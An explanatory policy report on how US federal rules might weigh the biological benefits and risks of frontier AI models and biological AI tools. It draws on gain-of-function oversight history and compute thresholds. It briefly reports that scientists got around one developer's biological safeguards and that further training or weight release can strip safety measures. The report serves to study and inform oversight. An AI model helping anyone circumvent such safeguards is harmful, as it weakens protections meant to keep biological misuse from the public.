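# Federal risk-benefit frameworks for the biological capabilities of frontier AI models

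## What a federal risk-benefit framework would decide

The most capable AI models can help scientists develop vaccines and drugs, and some of the same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon. A federal risk-benefit framework would give the US government rules for weighing those benefits and risks when a company wants to release such a model. In the United States, developers mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model, to which users, and with what safeguards, such as refusals, filters on questions and answers, account monitoring, and protection of the model's weights (its trained parameters) against theft. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, contrasts this with nuclear facilities, which the federal government sorts into hazard categories with required safeguards for each.

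The decision concerns two kinds of AI, frontier models and biological AI tools. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A biological AI tool is a model trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. A well-known example is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Both kinds are dual-use, meaning they can be used for beneficial and harmful purposes, and these uses are hard to separate. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, pointed out that scientists have modified pathogens for decades to learn how they work or to design vaccines, and that a malicious person could use the same techniques to make a pathogen more harmful. A rule that removed the capability from these models would also prevent their use in beneficial research.

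### How AI could add risk

In June 2025 more than 50 experts from government, industry and universities met in Washington to discuss AI and biology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarizes what they said. Many of them worried that general-purpose models, by answering questions and helping with planning and troubleshooting, might let more people cause harms that experts already know how to cause. Others worried that biological AI tools could let people who are already skilled cause worse harms than before.

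These concerns favor different policies. A developer can reduce any danger from a large number of beginners by limiting what the general public can access, but the small number of experts who might pose a danger look a lot like the people with the best reasons to use the model. Types of model also correspond only loosely to types of risk, because users can chain several models and tools.

How much risk AI adds in practice is uncertain. Some participants in Washington cautioned that biology still depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by working in a laboratory, and that experiments vary from place to place. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put a related point into mathematics. They treat an attack as a chain of stages and multiply the chances of getting through each one, given success at the stages before it. Take some invented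 numbers: an attacker has a 50% chance of getting the planning right and a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting through everything that comes after. A model that makes the planning certain to succeed doubles the attacker's overall chance, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. The chance has doubled and it is still small. (Anterola and colleagues add a warning: where attackers can choose among several routes past an obstacle, treating it as a single obstacle understates their chances.)

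### Uplift, marginal risk and residual risk

Uplift is how much better a person does a task with an AI model than with a stated alternative, such as internet search alone. Researchers can measure it with a controlled trial in which two groups attempt the same task and only one has the model. The result depends heavily on the alternative. Laboratory guides, videos and scientific papers already contain much of what a chatbot offers, as Batalis noted, so a comparison with people who have no resources would exaggerate the model's contribution.

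A federal framework would also decide how much uplift is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one company for setting its threshold at "material uplift" without defining how much counts as material. Measurements of uplift also become outdated quickly. According to one participant at the Washington meeting, research that shaped policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022.

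Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. Uplift describes how one person or group performs; marginal risk also depends on how many people would try to cause harm and how much harm they would do. Anterola and colleagues write the expected harm from each route to an attack as

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

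and they take the harm that AI adds to be the sum, over all routes, of expected harm with AI minus expected harm without it.

Their baseline, a world without AI, differs from the one in the definition of marginal risk. A new model that only matches a rival's might add a lot of risk compared with no AI, but almost none compared with what the rival's customers can already do. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's safety framework uses marginal risk to take other developers' behavior into account. This makes some sense, since holding back a model achieves little if an equally capable one is easily available. But if every developer compares its model only with the best one already available, each release can look harmless while the total risk keeps rising. A federal framework would have to set the baseline and probably also track the total risk.

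Residual risk is the risk that remains after the evaluator accounts for safeguards. The EU's AI Act uses the term in this sense when it requires providers of high-risk AI systems to bring residual risk to a level judged acceptable. A model could therefore show high uplift in tests without safeguards and still carry low residual risk in use, if the safeguards keep working.

Whether they hold up depends partly on how the model is released. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier, which they set at 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers. The multiplier is below 1 if access is restricted. It can rise above 1 for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters people can download, because the developer cannot recall the model or control its use, and users can remove the safety measures. The multiplier is a simplification, and the values that Anterola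 and colleagues try out for cyberattacks are their own assumptions.

A filter that stops an attacker may also stop a vaccine researcher who asks a similar question. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) proposes measuring both how safeguards change the help that a biology assistant gives and how often they interrupt legitimate requests. It includes the caveat that scores on its benchmark do not establish any reduction in real-world biological risk.

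### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A threshold is a value set in advance; if a measurement exceeds it, extra safety measures become necessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold.

- A compute threshold applies to the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train counts as posing systemic risk.
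- A capability threshold applies to what a model can do or help a person do. An example would be the ability to guide a beginner through acquiring a known biological weapon.
- A risk threshold applies to the estimated probability and size of harm. US aviation has one: the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

The measurements get harder as they get closer to what the public cares about. A developer can forecast training compute before training starts, but compute is a very imperfect guide to danger. Capability tests are a better guide, though they leave out how many people want to cause harm, what resources they have and how well society has prepared. Risk estimates include all of this in principle, but Koessler and colleagues considered such estimates too unreliable to settle decisions on their own. They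 recommended using compute thresholds as a first filter, capability thresholds as the main trigger for safety measures, and risk thresholds mostly to help set the capability thresholds.

That was in 2024, and companies' own policies have since relied mainly on capability thresholds. The problem with risk estimates remains. Anterola and colleagues tried in July 2026 to derive a numerical minimum standard for biology that could apply to every company, but concluded that the evidence was insufficient.

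### The parts of a framework

A threshold settles only one of the questions that a framework has to answer. The table lists the others along with it.

| Part | Question to settle | Possible answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Which models, developers and harms do the rules cover? | Frontier models only; biological AI tools as well |
| Trigger | What starts a review? | A threshold; a planned release; an incident |
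| Evaluator | Who tests the model and judges the results? | The developer; an outside auditor; a federal agency |
| Standard of proof | How strong must the evidence be, and who has to supply it? | The developer shows that the risk is low; the government shows that it is high |
| Benefits | At what point do benefits count? | When officials set the acceptable risk; in each release decision |
| Available decisions | What can the decision-maker choose? | Release; tiered access; delay; refusal |
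| Remedy | What follows a violation, or a danger found after release? | Fines; an order to restrict or shut down the model |
| Appeal | Who can contest a decision, and how quickly? | Developers; researchers who lose access |

A framework has to define which AI systems it covers, and this is easy to get wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover a system only if training it cost over $100 million in computing and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. An inexpensive biological AI tool that a university gave away would meet neither requirement. The bill also covers only systems that companies offer to others, although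 the breach that preceded it, at the AI platform Hugging Face, began inside an OpenAI test with an unreleased model. A framework also has to define which harms count. Batalis found no shared understanding of which biological outcomes should be considered concerning, and without one, evaluators do not know what to test for.

Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argued that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that the government needs clear triggers for action before a crisis. A framework would also have to decide who carries out the review. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models within the Commerce Department's standards institute (NIST), is one candidate. The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on November 10, 2026, would give the job to the National Security Agency. According to MeriTalk's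 *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would hand over covered models before release, and the agency would have 30 days to evaluate them, with a possible 30 more. Deployment would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations, but the developer could go ahead if the government failed to finish in time. That exception protects companies from a slow agency, but it also means that an understaffed agency approves models by default, and reviews of the hardest biological questions are the most likely to run over.

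The standard of proof determines who is harmed by uncertainty. When evidence is thin, requiring developers to show that a model is safe keeps useful models off the market, while requiring the government to show that a model is dangerous allows dangerous ones to be released. Companies have sometimes applied safeguards as a precaution, without definitive evidence that they were necessary. They can do that on their own judgment, but a federal agency restricting someone else's product would need a stated standard.

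Proposals have said less about benefits than about harms. Koessler and colleagues define risk in terms of harm alone and consider benefits earlier, when someone decides how much risk to accept. That decision also has to account for the cost of safety measures and the uncertainty about all of these factors. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to make it. Under this approach, a company cannot get around a limit by promising cures, but the same limit applies to a model with large medical benefits and to one with hardly any. The alternative is to weigh benefits release by release, but methods for estimating benefits are even less developed than those for estimating harm. For instance, Anterola and colleagues' calculation for cyberattacks leaves out the help that AI gives to defenders, which they say needs a parallel model.

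A framework that offers only approval or refusal would force many bad choices. Tiered access is a middle option that gives users different capabilities based on risk and on checks of who they are. (Companies often call this trusted access, and biosecurity groups call it managed access.) It depends on telling users apart, which can be difficult. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that working scientists had got around its biological safeguards, including limits on access from certain regions. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists meant harm.

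The form of release also limits the available remedies. An official can order a company to restrict a model that runs on the company's own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. Review of open-weight models would therefore have to come before release. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted this kind of preventive power, along with a duty of care for AI companies. The power to block a model makes appeals more important, because a mistaken refusal also harms the patients who would have benefited from the research.

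### Where federal law stood in late 2026

Congress has enacted no law that gives any agency broad authority over AI in biology, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026, updated November 16). The gap partly predates AI. The United States also has no overarching law on biosafety and biosecurity, and the only program with enforceable legal penalties covers a limited list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Most other oversight works through conditions on federal research money, so it misses privately funded work.

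Two White House policies from 2026 are related to this subject but do not cover it. The July policy on high-risk biological research applies when scientists plan to make or modify a dangerous agent that resulted from computational work. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the development of models that could design such agents, unless an entity of concern (such as a country of concern) takes part. The November policy on DNA synthesis requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must check customers and orders. These duties fall on the suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI model developers.

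No public federal framework yet weighs the biological benefits of a frontier model against its risks. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government access to new models before release and ruled out mandatory licensing. The administration finalized the resulting testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check whether it counts benefits. The newest federal step is a set of milestones for the voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September. Under the milestones, which the two sides set on December 3, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of 2026, then minimum internal standards and a board committee's review by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration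 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the milestones covers biology or weighing benefits against risks.

Congress may act next, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was still reworking the FRONTIER Act, one of the main House bills on frontier AI, and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. Several other bills and drafts were circulating in early December, and WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* found no clear consensus on which of their ideas could become law.

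## 2004 to 2024: weighing the risks and benefits of dangerous biological research

Proposals for AI borrow from two decades of federal attempts to weigh the benefits of risky biological research against its dangers. Accounts of these attempts usually start with *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, published by the National Research Council in 2004 and known as the Fink report after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee behind it. The committee identified seven kinds of experiments that should be reviewed before being carried out, defined by what they might produce rather than by which pathogen they used. It left publishing decisions to scientists and journals, and it proposed a national board to advise on the subject. The government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB).

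Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Biologists do it routinely, mostly without danger to the public, so the policy debate concerns the small part that might produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. That debate intensified in 2011, after two federally funded groups modified H5N1 avian influenza to spread between mammals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), critics feared both an accidental release and misuse of the published results. The experiments were already complete, so officials could only debate whether to publish the papers, both of which came out in 2012. In 2013, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) responded with a framework for deciding whether to fund similar influenza projects.

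Review before funding can prevent a dangerous experiment, but reviewers have to predict what the experiment will produce. Review before publication can only limit who learns about it.

In October 2014, after a series of safety failures at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for some gain-of-function research. The failures had not involved such research, but they made people doubt that laboratories could contain the pathogens they created. The pause covered projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Its scope therefore depended on both a short list of viruses and a judgment about each project's likely results. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about affected projects, and the government asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily.

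### How the Gryphon analysis modeled accidents

NIH paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million to assess the risks and benefits during the pause, according to CIDRAP News' *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Casagrande (2016) presented the results to NSABB in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. His team asked how much more dangerous work with a modified virus is than work with a natural one, and what work with the modified virus offers that other research does not.

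For accidents, the team multiplied three quantities:

risk = probability of an infection outside containment × probability that the outbreak escapes local control × consequences of a global outbreak

The team estimated the chance of an infection with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the equipment faults and human mistakes that could combine to cause it. It then simulated infections passing from person to person while health officials tried to stop them, to see whether an outbreak would escape local control. It estimated the global consequences with a standard epidemic model, which tracks how many people are susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered. Some inputs came from published studies and others from interviews with laboratory staff. The team ran the laboratory part of the model many times with inputs drawn from a range of plausible values.

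In the model, only a small minority of accidents started a local outbreak, even with the most contagious influenza viruses, and only a minority of those outbreaks became pandemics. In a second 2016 presentation under the same title, Casagrande showed how a reviewer could apply the results to a single proposal. In one of his examples, a modification made escape from local control two to three times as likely and worldwide deaths ten times as high, so the risk rose by a factor of 20 to 30. This estimate was still uncertain because nobody knew whether illnesses from such an accident would add to the usual yearly toll of influenza or replace part of it.

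These results are all ratios. The team was also asked to estimate the absolute risk of an accident, but could not. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, attributed this to a lack of data, especially data on human error. In their model, a person was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to the alarm as an exhaust fan was to fail. Yet they found only one source that directly measured human error in biological laboratories, and had to take most of their error rates from aerospace and nuclear power. The United States also had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents and near misses.

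Ratios of risks can be estimated despite some of this ignorance. If a laboratory worker is equally likely to make a mistake with the natural virus and the modified one, the unknown error rate cancels out. But the ratio is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how much risk an experiment adds. In an invented example, one experiment raises a yearly risk tenfold, from one in a billion to one in 100 million, and another doubles a different one, from one in 1,000 to one in 500. The second experiment adds far more risk but has the lower ratio.

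An NSABB working group raised this problem in its draft of NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016). The group added that changes of about twofold probably fell within the analysis's margin of uncertainty. The results also depended heavily on the comparison strain. Gryphon had first compared modified pandemic influenza viruses with the strain behind the 1918 pandemic, which was already so dangerous that almost any change looked small. The same experiments would have looked riskier against a milder strain. AI evaluators face the same problem when they choose a baseline for marginal risk.

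Even perfect accident records would not have told the team how much a given experiment would increase a virus's transmissibility in humans. The team could work out what would follow from such an increase, but Casagrande told NSABB that it was impossible to translate results in animals or cells into predictions about how a virus would spread among people.

### How it handled misuse

Gryphon assessed deliberate misuse separately and could quantify less of it. It reviewed past attacks and thefts, the security of high-containment laboratories, and the likely abilities and motives of different attackers. It concluded that the most plausible threats involved insiders. To compare deliberate acts with accidents, it modeled what would happen after an attacker had infected one or ten people. The NSABB working group noted that this left out the likelihood of an attack, which it saw no way to estimate.

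Without a probability for deliberate acts, Casagrande's team calculated how often one would have to occur to be as dangerous as accidents. For an act that secretly infected a member of the public, the threshold was once every 50 to 200 years. The calculation is useful because, although no one can say how often attacks will happen, it is easier to judge whether the true rate is likely to be above or below that figure. Given how often relevant thefts had occurred, the team thought security deserved as much attention as safety.

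The team also assessed information risk, the danger that someone would misuse what the research revealed. If scientists had already published a method for achieving a dangerous result, the team considered the risk already realized and concluded that further research added none. For one group of viruses, it found that little information risk remained.

Gryphon's rule is an early version of marginal risk, and it shows how much an assessment depends on how that risk is defined. A reviewer who applied the rule literally would find almost no information risk in a model that explained published methods to beginners, even though uplift studies try to detect whether a model makes such methods easier to follow. The team recorded where a published method required special skills, but it had no measure of how much the risk would grow if those skills became easier to acquire.

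### How it handled benefits

To assess benefits, Gryphon collected every argument for and against gain-of-function research it could find in the literature, contacted the people who had made them, and interviewed specialists in vaccines, drugs and disease surveillance. It then asked whether safer research could produce the same benefits. In some cases, safer research could not. For example, the team found that research to make influenza viruses grow better for vaccine production was the only way to improve production in the near term. In other cases, gain-of-function research was one of several sources of evidence. For example, it helped officials judge which animal influenza viruses might cause a pandemic, but other data contributed more.

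Gryphon sorted the benefits into categories, such as unique benefits and benefits that scientists could also get in other ways. It did not estimate how likely each benefit was or how many people it would help. The working group would have liked numbers but accepted that the assessment might be the best possible with the available methods. It also observed that Gryphon had examined the risks of the alternatives less thoroughly than their benefits. If a safer alternative has its own risks, omitting them makes the gain-of-function work look worse than it is.

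The analysis therefore produced relative numbers for accidents, a break-even frequency for some attacks, and written judgments for benefits, so nobody could subtract the risks from the benefits. Casagrande thought the lack of an agreed level of acceptable risk was an even more basic problem. He asked whether a hundredfold increase from a low level, or a tenfold one, was reason enough to refuse funding when a laboratory down the hall might be doing permitted work with a more dangerous natural pathogen. Without a benchmark, he argued, the ratios could help officials decide when to require extra precautions, but not whether the research was worth its risk. He proposed setting a maximum permitted risk for each level of laboratory containment, whatever the pathogen.

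### What the advisory board concluded

NSABB did not set such a limit. In May 2016 it unanimously adopted its working group's draft with minor edits, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB finalizes GOF guidance; White House to weigh in*. The draft concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed additional oversight. This research could produce a pathogen likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death.

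The working group recommended that experts from several fields review that subset before it was funded, and that oversight continue afterward. It accepted that some studies should never take place because their potential benefits did not justify their potential risks, but it left reviewers to identify them case by case. It also wanted oversight of privately funded research and a system for collecting data on laboratory accidents.

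The board moved away from calculation, which was reasonable given the evidence. The expensive analysis had helped the board decide what to examine, but the board could not rely on it to make the decisions, so it left those to reviewers and gave them principles to follow.

### The policies of 2017 and 2024

The White House issued guidance on reviewing such research in January 2017. HHS issued its own framework that December and was the only agency to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service. The May 2024 policy was meant to merge this system with older rules on dual-use research of concern, the federal term for work that others could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The Trump administration replaced the 2024 policy in July 2026. The table compares these policies with the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates listed pathogens and toxins by law.

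| Policy | What brings work under review | When officials act | Whom it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Possessing, using or transferring a listed pathogen or toxin | Registration, then continuing oversight | Everyone in the United States |
| 2014 pause | A named virus and an expected increase in danger | Before releasing new funds | Federally funded projects; others voluntarily |
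| 2017 HHS framework | An expected enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential | Before funding | Projects that HHS funds |
| 2024 policy, Category 1 | A listed agent and a worrying type of experiment | Before funding, with review by the institution and the funding agency | Federally funded research |
| 2024 policy, Category 2 | An expected pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, whatever the starting agent | Before funding, with a further review by the federal department | Federally funded research |

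When a rule applies to a list of pathogens, researchers can check in advance whether it covers their work. A rule based on consequences can cover a pathogen that nobody thought to list, but people will disagree about what it covers. For example, they disagree about a coronavirus study that NIH funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Some critics argue that the 2014 pause should have stopped the study and that HHS should later have reviewed it under the 2017 framework. Others reply that the experiment did not make the virus more transmissible. NIH reportedly concluded that neither policy applied.

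Outsiders could also learn little about how HHS weighed benefits in practice. The department did not release its reviewers' assessments or say how many proposals researchers had withdrawn after referral. It argued that confidentiality allowed candid criticism. Disclosure could also have revealed dangerous methods, but without it, AI policymakers have almost no public record of a decade of risk-benefit decisions.

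Every revision kept the limit to federally funded work. A 2023 Gryphon study cited by the Congressional Research Service estimated that the private sector conducts a quarter of US research on human pathogens. The Congressional Research Service (2023) noted that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, was still repeating a 2009 recommendation that HHS find a single body to assess the risk from unsupervised private research. Funding conditions can cover some work that the government does not fund. NIH's rules on genetic engineering, for instance, apply to all genetic engineering at an institution that accepts its grants, but not to a company that takes no grants.

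### Starting from capabilities that could cause a pandemic

In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues propose using this experience to decide what to test AI models for. They write mainly about biological AI tools. Evaluators had been testing different models for different dangers without agreeing on which mattered most. Pannu and colleagues argue that biologists had already spent years on a closely related question.

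They recommend testing for capabilities rather than for knowledge of particular pathogens. Modern biotechnology often combines parts of different organisms, so a list of whole organisms can miss a new danger and give officials a false sense of security. They would still use lists to control physical access to pathogens. They also advise against building tests around specific attack scenarios, drawing on a 2006 National Academies panel that considered it futile to predict exactly how future attackers would misuse biology.

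Testing for every possible biological harm would take too much effort, so Pannu and colleagues would next narrow the set of capabilities. They would start with those that could enable, speed up or simplify the creation of something transmissible enough to cause a pandemic in people, or a comparable disaster in animals, plants or the environment. A toxin or a non-transmissible pathogen can do terrible harm, but the harm doesn't keep spreading as a pandemic does. Category 2 of the 2024 policy sets the same priority for laboratory research. Pannu and colleagues also cite the Fink report, among others, on the practical and legal difficulty of restricting scientific information. If restrictions are hard to maintain, it makes sense to reserve them for the worst cases.

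Finally, they want evaluators to run these tests before release, and developers to decide in advance which result is unacceptable and how they will respond if a model reaches it. Their paper matches categories of dual-use research from the 2024 policy with emerging AI capabilities. They considered only one of their examples fully realized and scientifically validated.

The case for this order of priority is strong if pandemics account for most of the expected harm, which depends on probabilities as well as consequences. A non-transmissible agent might be much easier for a beginner to use, and tests limited to pandemics would miss a model that helped with it. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach departs from traditional biosafety, which pays more attention to common, smaller accidents. They present it as a starting point and want evaluators to assess the other capabilities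 too.

Testing a model's biological abilities can itself be dangerous, unlike testing in most other areas of AI. To find out whether a model's biological design works, someone usually has to make it, and making a dangerous design could cause the accident the test is supposed to prevent. The US government has therefore asked for harmless substitute tasks. Evaluators then have to infer a dangerous ability from a result on something else, as Gryphon had to do with animal experiments.

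### How far the comparison with AI holds

A reviewer of a research proposal knows who will do the work, where, and for what purpose. Under the 2024 policy, as Batalis described it, the investigator and the institution had to prepare a risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risk, and the funder then reviewed both. Even the Select Agent Program, which has much broader coverage, had only 8,599 registered people at 226 organizations in 2023. A released model can have millions of users, each with their own purposes, and the developer knows little about most of these users.

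*Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, proposes dealing with this by asking whether a model makes high-consequence harm meaningfully more likely, regardless of what any user intends. This works for deciding which capabilities to test but helps less with assessing benefits, because Gryphon needed to know an experiment's purpose to ask whether a safer one would do the same job. To repeat that exercise for a frontier model, officials would need to know what biologists use the model for and what they would use instead.

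The most helpful simplification in Gryphon's risk calculation also doesn't carry over to AI models. Gryphon could cancel out the unknown accident rate because it was roughly the same for both viruses. For a released model, the main unknown is how many people will try to cause harm, and the model might change that number by making an attack seem feasible. If it does, the number differs between the two sides of the comparison and no longer cancels. AI misuse is much closer to Gryphon's work on attackers than to its work on accidents, and the team had no probabilities for attackers. Gryphon's break-even method might still be useful, since officials could ask how many additional attempts would outweigh a model's expected benefits.

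Private companies pay for most frontier models, so a rule tied to federal funding, like the 2017 and 2024 policies, would miss nearly all of them. The Select Agent Program is a better legal precedent because it applies regardless of who funds the research, but Congress had to pass a law to create it.

The comparison is strongest for how a model is released. A company can supervise a model on its own servers somewhat as an institution supervises a laboratory, while releasing an open-weight model is closer to publishing a paper. Pannu and colleagues describe an academic group that, as a precaution, left the genomes of some viruses out of the training data for a model it released openly. Within weeks, other scientists had trained the model further on data of that kind.

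## 2023 to 2024: federal thresholds based on computing power

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers of the largest AI models to report to the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense, so it covered private companies that a rule tied to federal funding would have missed. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) calls the order the first federal mechanism for governing AI developers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

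### What developers had to report

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined partly by what they could do. One example is a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use a biological weapon (Federal Register, 2023). A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, so the definition did not depend on the risk that remained after safeguards. It also included models that someone could easily modify to reach a dangerous level of performance.

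The government had no agreed test for any of this in 2023, and the order used compute to decide who had to report. Until the Commerce Department set better technical conditions, the duty applied to any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the trigger was 10^23. Companies above either line had to report:

- the training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it against sophisticated threats;
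- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

NIST was supposed to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use, but a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

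The reporting rule gave officials no power to delay or block a release, so a company whose harmless model exceeded the threshold lost little more than the time spent on paperwork. The rule also didn't require companies to report a model's benefits. Other parts of the order directed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to consider how AI could counter biological threats and the Commerce Department to study the benefits and risks of open-weight models, but nobody had to weigh a particular model's benefits against its risks.

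### Calculating a model's training compute

The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the pieces of data it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

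Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, makes a good example because Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, give both numbers. Each token is a single letter of DNA. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The estimate for the larger version of Evo 2 is 22 times the biological threshold and about one forty-fifth of the general one. The smaller version, with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens, comes to 1.008 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% above the biological threshold. If the actual parameter count were 6.9 billion, rounded up to 7 billion, the estimate would fall just below the threshold. The formula is also less exact for Evo 2 than for the transformer models it is usually applied to, because Evo 2 has a different architecture.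 The larger version is far enough above the biological threshold that this doesn't matter, but officials would have needed the developers' own records to tell whether the smaller one crossed it.

Evo 2's developers never had to report it. They announced the model in February 2025, according to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, a month after the order was revoked. Even under the order, it would have been unclear whether they had to report the model. The rule on models named only companies, while a companion rule on large computing clusters also named individuals and other organizations. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit, developed Evo 2 with universities and companies including NVIDIA. The model's weights are public, and Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports more than 100,000 downloads from one site.

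### Why compute was attractive

Developers can forecast compute, so a threshold can alert the government to a model before it exists. Compute is also hard to dispute because officials can check a developer's figure against the number of chips it used and how long they ran, whereas experts could argue for months about whether a model would help a beginner make a weapon. Rivera adds that risk is especially hard to estimate for a new technology with no past incidents to learn from.

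The choice also had some scientific support. Researchers had found that language models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more compute, a pattern known as scaling laws. If the most capable models are the most dangerous and take the most compute to train, a high threshold will cover them while exempting small developers.

Biological models needed a lower threshold because they were much smaller. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* examined nearly a hundred of them and highlighted one that exceeded the threshold, the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 10^23 operations, which matches Epoch AI's figure. OpenAI had used about as much compute for GPT-3 three years earlier. A Chinese university and a Chinese company built xTrimoPGLM-100B, so a US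 reporting rule would have been hard to apply to them.

The biological trigger therefore covered very few models at first. Epoch AI found more than a dozen models within a factor of ten of the threshold and estimated that training compute in this field was growing eight- to tenfold each year. At that rate, developers would have routinely crossed the threshold within about a year, whether or not their models were dangerous.

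### Why compute is a poor measure of danger

The table compares four biological models with the order's trigger. The figures for AlphaFold3 and RFdiffusion come from Rivera.

| Model | What it does | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the 10^23 trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RFdiffusion | Designs new proteins | 2.14 × 10^20 | About 1/470 |
| AlphaFold3 | Predicts the structures of proteins | 1.38 × 10^23 | 1.4 times |
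| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Models and generates protein sequences | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times |
| Evo 2, larger version | Models and generates DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 times |

Rivera argues that designing new proteins could create more hazards than predicting structures, yet RFdiffusion, a design model, is far below the trigger, while AlphaFold3, which predicts structures, is above it. Small models can also be very good at specialized tasks. On a public benchmark for predicting the effects of mutations, a simple model with only a few parameters ranked tenth out of 72, ahead of some much larger ones.

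The threshold would have to fall by a factor of several hundred to include RFdiffusion. Hundreds and perhaps thousands of biological models are publicly available, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI’s RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), and many come from academic groups with little money. At that level, officials would receive many reports and have little idea which ones to worry about.

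Training compute also doesn't show what data a model learned from. Brixi and colleagues left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, out of Evo 2's training data. When they tested the model on proteins from viruses that infect humans, its predictions had no correlation with how well the proteins worked in experiments. As released, Evo 2 was therefore bad at one of the tasks that most concern biosecurity experts, even though its training compute was 22 times the trigger. The developers of the protein model ESM3 got a similar result when they compared a version trained without data on concerning viral proteins with one that had the data. The version without the data did worse on viral proteins but not much worse on other proteins. Leaving out data might not always work so well. The Johns Hopkins center cites a study of another protein model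 in which removing whole categories of protein structure from the training data barely affected performance on them.

Further training can undo these precautions, as it did for the first Evo model, and usually takes far less compute than the original training. A rule that counts only the original training run would classify the model the same way before and after it was trained on data about dangerous viruses.

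Better algorithms also weaken the link between compute and capability. Evo 2's architecture can be trained on DNA more efficiently than a standard transformer, so an equally good model needs less compute. The Johns Hopkins center expected such progress, along with better chips, to change what the threshold meant within a few years, and asked officials to revise it regularly. Developers can also improve results after training. Brixi and colleagues got better DNA designs from Evo 2 by using more compute to search through possible outputs, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't count.

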